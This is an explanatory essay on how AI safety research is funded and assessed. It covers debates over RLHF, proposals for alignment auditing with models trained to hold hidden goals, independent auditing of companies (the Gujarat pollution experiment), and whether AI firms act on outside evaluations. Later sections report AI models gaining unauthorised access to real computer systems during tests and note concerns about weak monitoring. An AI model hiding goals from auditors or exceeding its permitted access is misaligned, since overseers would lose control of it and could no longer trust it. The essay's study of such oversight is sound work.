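1. The model writes several answers to a request, and people say which they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).
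3. Further training makes the first model more likely to write answers with high scores.

The method teaches a model to produce what its judges like. This makes the model more helpful, but a wrong answer that looks good can also score well, so the method becomes less reliable as the work gets harder for people to check.

| Project | Safety reason | What Ngo says it led to |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI), RLHF for a language model | A first step towards supervising AI whose work people cannot easily judge | Techniques used in ChatGPT |
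| WebGPT (OpenAI), a model that browses the internet | A model that can look things up will be more honest | ChatGPT, which one researcher described to him as "WebGPT minus the Web" |
| Sparrow (DeepMind), a chatbot trained with RLHF | Better alignment of chatbots with human judgement | Google's Gemini models |
| A general language assistant (Anthropic) | Researchers need a capable assistant on which to study alignment | Claude |

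Ngo thinks a far-sighted person interested only in capability would have done most of the engineering work on RLHF the same way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". The method was supposed to lead to better ways of supervising AI, but in Ngo's view it rarely did.

Ngo also objects to the argument from "overhang". On this argument, it is safer for researchers to make an easy advance now, because otherwise somebody will make it later, when more computing power is available, and progress will then be dangerously abrupt. He replies that safety researchers have used this argument to speed up one input to AI after another, each time assuming that something else would limit progress, and that eventually no such limit is left.

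Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is more confident that many people reasoned towards whatever gave them influence, money and prestige. He includes himself, because prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Motives are hard to establish, though, and Ngo got at least one detail wrong. He criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back the paper on how models improve with size, but withdrew the criticism after commenters pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed publishing the paper for about six months.

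The comments also include Jan Kulveit's account of his research group in Prague, which discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, decided not to write about them and went on with theory. He says the group got almost no credit for this, since funders cannot easily reward a decision not to publish. It had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. The group might have grown and become better known if it had published the ideas.

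### Christiano's defence of the work

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, had already answered many of these objections in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He never thought RLHF would solve alignment. He wanted to study more ambitious methods, such as debate or having people use AI helpers to judge work they could not judge alone. These methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical, so he first needed to show that the basic method worked.

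He adds that researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by predicting them, and that few people will work on a speculative flaw in RLHF while ordinary flaws remain unfixed. A community that avoided everything useful to industry would also lack the engineering skill to implement its own ideas.

On the harm, Christiano argues that safety researchers were a small part of the field, that others would have developed RLHF soon anyway, and that training a model to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess is that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

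Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this figure implausible. Habryka explained that he put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money sped up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI.

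Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether imitation would have been enough. Ngo cites OpenAI's report that its testers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. On his reading, GPT-3 had learned from examples of good answers. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that the small model had been trained to please those same testers, and Ngo conceded that correcting for this might greatly reduce the effect. He and Habryka also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which produced unhinged replies and apparently had no RLHF. Sydney is only one example, and Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about its training.

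Christiano's defence, that somebody else would have developed RLHF, reduces his team's credit for the benefits as well as its blame for the harm. If others would have developed it six months later, his team brought forward six months of safety research and also six months of better products. He accepts this, and replied to one critic that most science has its effect by making things happen sooner.

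He also conceded that RLHF research is not automatically alignment research and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. The objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up methods did not work very well on GPT-3. If the models were too weak for the research that RLHF was meant to enable, there was less reason to hurry.

### Three tests, applied to RLHF

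Ngo suggests several ways for researchers to guard against fooling themselves. They should distrust arguments for doing something harmful now to prevent more of it later, much as they would distrust an investor who promised to leave a stock-market bubble just before it burst. They should choose as if many others would make the same choice. They should also state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it when those beliefs prove wrong. An assessor can turn the dispute into three questions that do not require reading anyone's mind:

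| Question | What to ask for | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would someone who wanted only capability have done the same work? | Competing projects, product plans, and anything the team did that a product team would have skipped | Good safety work can also sell |
| What result would end the project? | A dated statement from before the experiments | Early exploration may have no such result, though it can have a time limit |
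| Does money move after a negative result? | Budgets and staff numbers before and after | One failure may be bad luck, and the change may take years |

Whether someone interested only in capability would have worked on RLHF depends on the year. In 2017 they probably would not have, if Christiano is right that most researchers thought the method impractical. By 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all using it to build assistants, and a product team would clearly have done the same.

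Some of the research remained distinctive. A follow-up paper on summarising text measured how far a model could train against the reward model before its summaries got worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone and is seldom impressed by such research, but he was pleased that the researchers had foreseen this breakdown and measured it. Ngo said that learning of this moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Each paper or experiment is therefore best judged separately, because the label "RLHF" covers work that addresses the stated problem and work that does not.

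On the second question, Christiano's plan had dates but apparently no stopping point. He hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious method by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as planned. In his retrospective, he does not name a result that would have ended the work. The team could have agreed in advance to pause if, by a certain date, no follow-up method beat plain RLHF on tasks that people cannot judge without help.

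The answer to the third question is the worst. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising advanced AI, and says neither got very far. OpenAI later created its Superalignment team for this problem but, by most accounts, never gave it close to the computing power it had promised. Meanwhile, RLHF became a standard part of making chatbots. However, Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to return to theory, and Anthropic now has a team working on the supervision problem, led by Sam Marks.

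RLHF was a plausible safety project at the start. Within about five years it had largely become product development, though many people still called it alignment. A funder who approved it in 2017 and never reassessed it would have missed the change.

A project that fails the first test may still be worth doing, since work that makes AI safer often makes it easier to sell too. As Marks points out in the comments on Ngo's essay, researchers also need to try the simple method first, or they cannot tell whether a complicated one adds anything. But money given specifically for safety probably achieves more on problems that customers do not notice.

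### Whether alignment research needs a shared metric

All three tests would be easier to apply if the field could measure its progress. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes a way to measure progress in one part of alignment research. He observes that people who design AI architectures or make models run faster know what they are trying to improve, whereas alignment researchers struggle even to explain their aim. As a result, newcomers don't know what to work on, a few prominent people decide what counts as important, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more money.

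In his proposal, one group of researchers trains a hidden fault into a model, such as a secret aim. Other researchers build tools for finding such faults, and an AI agent uses them to investigate the model. A tool is good if it helps the agent find more of the hidden faults across a standard set of such models. Because the investigator is an AI, researchers can easily repeat the test, whereas a human investigator who has learned the answer cannot take the same test again.

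Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of seeing a problem, and that no existing measure can compare these with the old ones. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, they would have missed most later progress, because they could not have known which number mattered. He thought that a bad metric was worse than none and that young researchers should learn to judge research for themselves. Marks agreed about bad metrics but replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when their bomb released far more energy per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

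Two other researchers raised practical difficulties. Fabien Roger expected most tools to find a given fault either almost always or almost never, so small improvements in an average score would mean little. He thought the hard and valuable part was building good test models. Marks agreed that this was the hard part. Marks's first test model had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though he thought he could now build another in 1.5 to 3 months. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous cases. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so just talking to them works well, but he did not expect that to work on the systems that worried him most.

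Greenblatt's objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the score as evidence of safety. The test can contain only faults that researchers know how to create, so a tool might find them all and still miss one that arose by itself. This would be another case of the streetlight problem. But Marks's metric has an advantage over most measures of research. The people who planted the fault know the right answer, so the metric can show that a tool does not work, which a count of papers cannot do.

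A funder could get much of the benefit and limit the damage by having separate groups build the test models and the tools, replacing the models regularly, and checking whether scores merely reflect the agent's general ability. It should also keep part of its budget for research that has no metric yet, since a newcomer with an idea like Ngo's would otherwise score zero.

### Large joint and state-funded projects

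Governments could spend far more on AI safety than philanthropists do. Wentworth has argued that this could make the field worse, and says he would prefer no funding to public funding. He thinks the most successful ideas in a field are the ones its typical researchers favour, whatever its best researchers think. In his account, when a politician who does not understand the problem provides a huge budget, officials rely on the recognised experts. Many newcomers arrive with projects that only sound relevant, and they soon become the recognised experts and defend standards that suit their own work.

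He compares this with cancer research, where he suspects that much of the money achieves little. Cancer treatments have still improved steadily, because clinical trials eventually show which ones work. Alignment has no such check, so he expects the useful work to be lost among the rest. He illustrates this with a tale in which a farmer forces a leprechaun to show him the tree where the leprechaun's gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon round the tree and fetches a shovel, but comes back to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest.

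Critics answered that even a very wasteful system would produce more than a few hundred perfectly coordinated amateurs. One critic pointed to French mathematics, which has many secure, publicly funded posts and had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. Others replied that mathematicians can check a proof, but a correct proof in alignment may have nothing to do with real AI systems. The critic who cited France also doubted that private funders choose better, since in his experience most also go by superficial signs.

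The earlier calculation helps show why they disagree. With 10,000 researchers instead of 100, the same renewal rule would still leave only about one in 65 on the central problem after two rounds, but that would be about 110 people instead of one. This is a large gain if those people can find each other and get their results noticed, but it may be no gain if the other 7,000 decide what gets published and who gets hired. Wentworth's preference for no public money therefore goes too far, at least for research whose failures an experiment can expose. His argument is stronger for theoretical work, where a large programme could fund decades of work without anyone learning whether any of it helped.

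Merging existing groups raises a similar problem. A commenter on Ngo's essay imagined merging about a dozen AI safety organisations under one head, who would set the strategy and allocate staff. The commenter thought young researchers often copy the most respected person without understanding why, and that clear instructions might serve them better. A single organisation could also pay for experiments that none of the original groups could afford. But if its head backed the wrong approach, no independent funder would remain to support people who disagreed, and most experts qualified to review the programme would work for the organisation.

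A joint or state programme can reduce these risks in how it hands out money:

- At least two bodies with separate budgets and different reviewers should make grants, so that one group's taste does not decide everything.
- Each large project should state at the start what result would end it, and somebody who does not depend on the project should decide whether that result has occurred.
- Part of the budget should pay people to show that the programme's favoured methods fail, and their next grant should not depend on the researchers they criticise.
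- Researchers who abandon an approach for good reasons should be able to get another grant. Alice learned something true about a hard problem, and in Wentworth's story she left the field with nothing to show for it.

The programme's accounts will show whether it follows these rules. If in five years the programme has never closed a major project early, its negative results probably do not affect where the money goes, though it may have chosen every project well.

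## Choosing and paying independent auditors

Funders can rarely see whether a research programme closed its failed projects, and customers rarely know whether a company ran the tests it reports. Both usually depend on an independent auditor, a reviewer outside the organisation who checks its claims against public and non-public evidence. But the organisation under review normally chooses the auditor, pays them and decides whether to rehire them, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client.

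Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Credit ratings come closest to an exception, because a few agencies charge investors instead of the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. In the United States, three former chairmen of the SEC urged Congress to make companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress left this out of its 2002 reform of auditing.

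### What a false report is worth to an auditor

Suppose a client is worth 500 to an auditor over the coming years, and an unfavourable report would lose that client with a probability of 0.6. Honesty then costs the auditor 0.6 × 500 = 300 on average. A false report costs nothing unless somebody re-checks the work. If the chance of a re-check is q and the penalty for a false report is F, the false report pays unless

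qF > 300.

With a penalty of 1,000, somebody would have to re-check more than 30% of reports. If they re-checked only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 3,000, which may be more than a small audit firm could pay.

If a regulator assigns auditors by lottery and clients cannot dismiss them, an unfavourable report no longer affects the auditor's future work. The 300 therefore falls to zero, and even rare re-checks make honesty the better choice. But the client can still offer a bribe, and it will pay up to 150 to avoid an honest report that would bring it fines of 150.

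| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client picks the auditor, 10% re-checks | 300 | 100 | False report |
| Lottery, 10% re-checks | 0 | 100 | Honest report |
| Lottery, 10% re-checks, bribe of 150 | 150 | 100 | False report |
| Lottery, 20% re-checks, bribe of 150 | 150 | 200 | Honest report |

The fee also matters, because an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements saves money by inventing them, no matter who hired the auditor. The example leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep some auditors honest even when honesty loses them money.

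### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. An auditor had to visit three times a year, measure water and air pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off any that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

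Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this type of audit in the regions around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
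- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

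Near the end, the colleges also visited plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Invented readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

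The new rules cut that figure to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. This is evidence against some psychologists' view that auditors cannot be impartial towards clients whatever their incentives, although auditors who get their clients by lottery also have less chance to grow close to them.

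More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference between the two groups, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

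The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the best-paid auditors got only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, less than the cost of travelling to a plant and analysing its samples, which was about 26,000 rupees. An auditor who cared only about the bonus would have kept inventing numbers, so the fear of losing well-paid work or a licence probably mattered too.

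Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

In a later companion experiment by the same economists, "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018), the regulator doubled its own inspections of some Gujarat plants and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits apparently found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. A lottery is therefore a poor way to choose which plants to inspect if inspectors already know where the worst problems are, even though it is a good way to choose who audits a plant.

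### Using the Gujarat rules elsewhere

These rules would be hard to copy in other fields, mainly because pollution is unusually easy to re-check. Two people can sample the same chimney and compare results, but two experts who disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous may have no agreed way to settle the question. In such a field, a bonus for matching the re-check would reward auditors for guessing what the second expert will think. A regulator could still pay for accuracy on questions that have a right answer, such as whether the company ran a test and reported its result correctly.

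Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. A lottery achieves much less when only three firms can do the work, because each will meet the client again and may hope to sell it other services. The regulator's willingness to punish also mattered. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the sample. Even so, around three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit. Since the experiment lasted only two years, it could not show whether the re-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

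Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years when a business is complicated, since learning its books is expensive. But long assignments may make auditors less strict. In "Monitoring Global Supply Chains" (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when the individual auditor had visited the factory before. These are correlations, but the result on payment agrees with the experiment in Gujarat. A body that assigns auditors for several years could keep the same audit firm but change the individual auditors, or have a fresh team re-check part of their work.

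### Responsible Care

Many industries prefer to set their own rules and judge their own compliance. The American chemical industry did this in October 1989, when its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the effort to the others.

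Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, so using less office paper might be enough. Members graded their own progress and sent the result to the association with the chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association never expelled a member for falling short.

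King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with the rest of the industry. It used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same line of business.

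The companies that joined were larger and better known than non-members, but they also polluted more than comparable companies. After the programme began, non-members increased the rate at which they cut toxic emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, and members by under 2. When King and Lenox relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They therefore had good evidence that membership had not sped up improvement, but only weak evidence that it had slowed it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

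Later research supports the less favourable reading on pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed the industry until 2001 and reported in 2013 that membership had raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that membership had cut the accident rate by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas other people bear most of the harm from pollution. Members therefore had their own reasons to follow the advice on accidents, and a programme that mainly spread good practice may have been enough to reduce them.

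King and Lenox thought the programme could hide poor performers, because membership made companies look alike to outsiders. They contrasted the programme with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which a case study had judged highly successful. The institute could rely on a government regulator, to which it had twice shown its assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who do not depend on the industry and can find out what each company does.

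The chemical industry moved some way in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a management system and now required third-party verification of a new security programme. King cites a federal report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that credits the study with helping to improve Responsible Care. He adds that the more successful programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

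### When a company's promise to police itself becomes real

Some such promises are kept. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these plants later complied better with the law.

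Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because a company under threat has a reason to promise whatever will make the threat go away, while one that volunteers is more likely to mean it. Regular inspection gives the volunteer a reason to keep going when the promise becomes inconvenient. An assessor should therefore find out what was happening to a company in the months before it made a promise.

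Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through on self-regulation, so it worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement. In a 2011 follow-up study, they found that plants that reported their own violations improved, and that regulators shifted inspections away from them. This saves effort as long as only sincere companies report themselves, but if reporting reliably leads to fewer inspections, insincere companies have a reason to report too.

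A certificate does not prove that a firm follows a standard closely. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) examined firms in China that held certificates for international management standards. How closely the firms followed the standards depended partly on whether their customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. All of them held the same kind of certificate, so a customer who asked only for that would have learned little about their compliance.

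### How auditing drifts towards paperwork

Assigning auditors by lottery and paying them centrally can free them to report what they find, but it does not ensure that they examine anything important. The accounting scholar Michael Power drew wide attention to this problem. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argues that auditing spread because politicians and the public demanded accountability, and that these demands often exceed what audits can deliver.

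People want to know whether a hospital treats its patients well. An auditor with a few days and no medical training cannot judge that, but can check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring its own quality and whether its records look complete. The hospital then adds measures and written procedures to make itself easier to inspect. Its staff spend more time on whatever leaves a record, and the next auditor finds more to approve. A summary of Power's research for the REF, the official British assessment of university research, gives value-for-money audits as an example of this drift. They were supposed to examine whether public policies worked, but tended to examine measurable outputs and cost-efficiency.

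Even a perfectly honest auditor could have confirmed that a company followed Responsible Care's waste code without learning whether its toxic emissions had fallen. The company could then have received a certificate for following the code even if doing so had not reduced its emissions, a problem known as means–ends decoupling.

Writing in The Independent in 1994, Power said that business and government needed strict and often very demanding outside checks, because fraud and waste would otherwise grow. He objected that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers critics who asked how the effects he described persist, and points to his later work on audit trails. In that work, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he argues that auditing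 is not inherently harmful to an organisation's values and may strengthen them.

The Gujarat experiment supports this more moderate position. Under the old rules, the audits were close to the empty ritual that Power describes, even though the auditors were supposed to measure pollution directly. Once the auditors had a reason to measure it properly, the same kind of audit helped to reduce pollution. Power's argument applies most strongly where auditors cannot directly measure what they are auditing.

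### What an auditor must be allowed to see

An auditor's conclusions can be no better than the evidence the organisation lets them examine. Before relying on a report, a reader should find out which of these the auditor saw:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How an unsafe organisation could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | A procedure exists | Nobody follows it |
| Completed forms and logs | Staff recorded that they followed it | They filled in the forms afterwards |
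| Raw results, including failed and abandoned tests | The published summary is accurate | The tests cannot detect the danger |
| The product or process itself, with the auditor's own tests | The claim holds on the day of the test | Managers prepared for the visit |
| Decisions made after bad results | Findings change what the organisation does | Nobody looked hard enough to get a bad result |

Auditors also need to choose what they examine and when. In Gujarat, plants under both sets of rules knew when auditors would visit, so they could run their cleaning equipment harder on those days. Only the re-checkers arrived without warning. An auditor who picks ten test records at random learns more than one who reads ten that managers selected, and staff are likely to speak more freely without their managers in the room.

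Companies have fair reasons to limit access. Raw records may contain trade secrets or personal data, and details of a security weakness could help an attacker. An auditor can examine such material under a duty of confidentiality and publish the conclusion without the details. But the contract should let the auditor report serious problems directly to a regulator or another body that can act on them, and should not let the client edit the conclusion. It should also let the auditor publish a list of everything the client refused to show them, which gives the client a reason to refuse less.

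## Checking whether AI companies act on outside reviews

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator read the reports and could cut off a plant's power. Outside reviewers of AI models rarely report to anyone with similar authority. They give their findings to the company and sometimes publish them, and the company decides how to respond. To judge whether these reviews improve safety, an assessor has to check what happened after each report.

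Outside reviews are also fairly scarce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. Companies had run 68% of the evaluations internally, and developers had funded some of the evaluators that ran the rest.

### Following a finding to its remedy

An assessor can keep a log with one row for each finding and follow it through five stages:

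1. Finding: write down a single fault, the model or practice it concerns, and when the company learned of it.
2. Severity: copy the rating the reviewer gave before the company replied. If there was none, compare the fault with the thresholds in the company's own safety framework.
3. Reply: record whether the company accepted the finding, disputed it or stayed silent. A convincing argument that the reviewer was wrong can close the row.
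4. Change: name what the company altered. It may have changed a model, a safeguard or who has access, or only the wording of a document.
5. Check: find out who tested the change, and whether they were free to report that it had failed.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes formal rules for corrections and retesting. The company would send a record of its corrections, and the reasons for them, to the reviewer and to a body that supervises reviewers. The reviewer would then retest the product in the settings where people use it and check whether the corrections had broken anything.

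Without such rules, a finding can get through the first four stages but not the last. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported a problem with OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed this. But AISI could not run proper tests on the final version. The log should therefore show a reply and a change, but no independent check by AISI.

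Anthropic's response to several incidents in summer 2026 is easier to follow. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, and AISI reported a further incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named AISI's report, explained what the company thought had gone wrong and described changes it had made over the previous month. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, since only such a review could show whether the changes worked.

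### What happened to 179 serious findings

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two co-authors tracked company responses on a much larger scale in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. They collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then looked for public signs that anyone had acted on them.

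| | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86%) |

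The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so a company can't easily object that they imposed an outside standard. They counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it with the finding. They did not count general statements about taking safety seriously, or real repairs that a company announced without mentioning the report.

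The study's main limit is that it misses private fixes. Like the scorecards of companies' promises, it can count only what companies both did and documented, which was 25 of 179 findings, or 14%. The public record is therefore consistent with companies having acted on anywhere from 14% of the findings, if they credited every fix, to all of them, if they credited about one fix in seven.

Companies have reasons to fix a fault quietly. Describing it might help attackers, and admitting that it was serious might help someone suing the company. Companies also had little time to respond to a finding from August 2026. But the 25 documented responses may not all have solved the problems they addressed, because a mitigation could meet the study's definition without anyone having retested it.

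Evaluators could narrow the range by repeating their original tests on current models. If a fault has gone, the company may have fixed it or it may have disappeared by accident in a newer model, but either way the danger is smaller. If the fault is still there two years later, it is implausible that the company fixed it privately. Until someone repeats the tests, the 86% is strong evidence that companies rarely disclose what they do in response to reviews, but only weak evidence of how often they act on them.

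Governments seldom forced companies to act on adverse findings. The study found that policy took up 40 of the 211 findings to some extent, but only one case involved binding action. It compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

### METR's review of May 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish, show the stages in more detail. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three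 months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed this, but five had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had then contacted them to clarify what they meant. One of the five never directly answered the question. The other 15 had committed to very little, because the lowest option was a chance of less than 50%.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades problems as minor, significant or critical, where critical problems are those likely to overturn the main conclusion. METR found several significant problems but no critical ones. It shared a list of disagreements with Anthropic in March and a draft in April, then produced two versions of the review. The original assesses the report as METR received it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will make two corrections and leaves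 out the problems they would solve.

| METR's finding | Severity | Treatment in the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| The report counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed, because METR expected a correction |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | Removed, because METR expected a correction |
| The lowest answer covered any chance from 0% to 50% | Significant | Remains |
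| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Remains |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Remains |

In the log's terms, the updated version credits Anthropic with a change when it had only replied. Someone who read only that version would think METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, although the original lists a significant one. METR published both versions together, explained the differences, recommended the original, and promised another update if Anthropic's revisions materially affected its opinions. It had also issued two versions of an earlier review in March. Other reviewers might be less careful, so an assessor should always ask for the first version and check that the company's current report contains the expected corrections.

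Both corrections concern wording, which is the easiest thing to change. Anthropic could hardly rerun a survey for a report it had already published, so an assessor can check its next report to see whether it acted on the remaining findings. METR had recommended a larger sample, more neutral questions, an answer option for chances below 1%, and other measures that might give earlier warning.

### When a reviewer agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

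METR agreed in May that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field.

The same thing happened with Anthropic's next report, of August 2026, in which Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.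 After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

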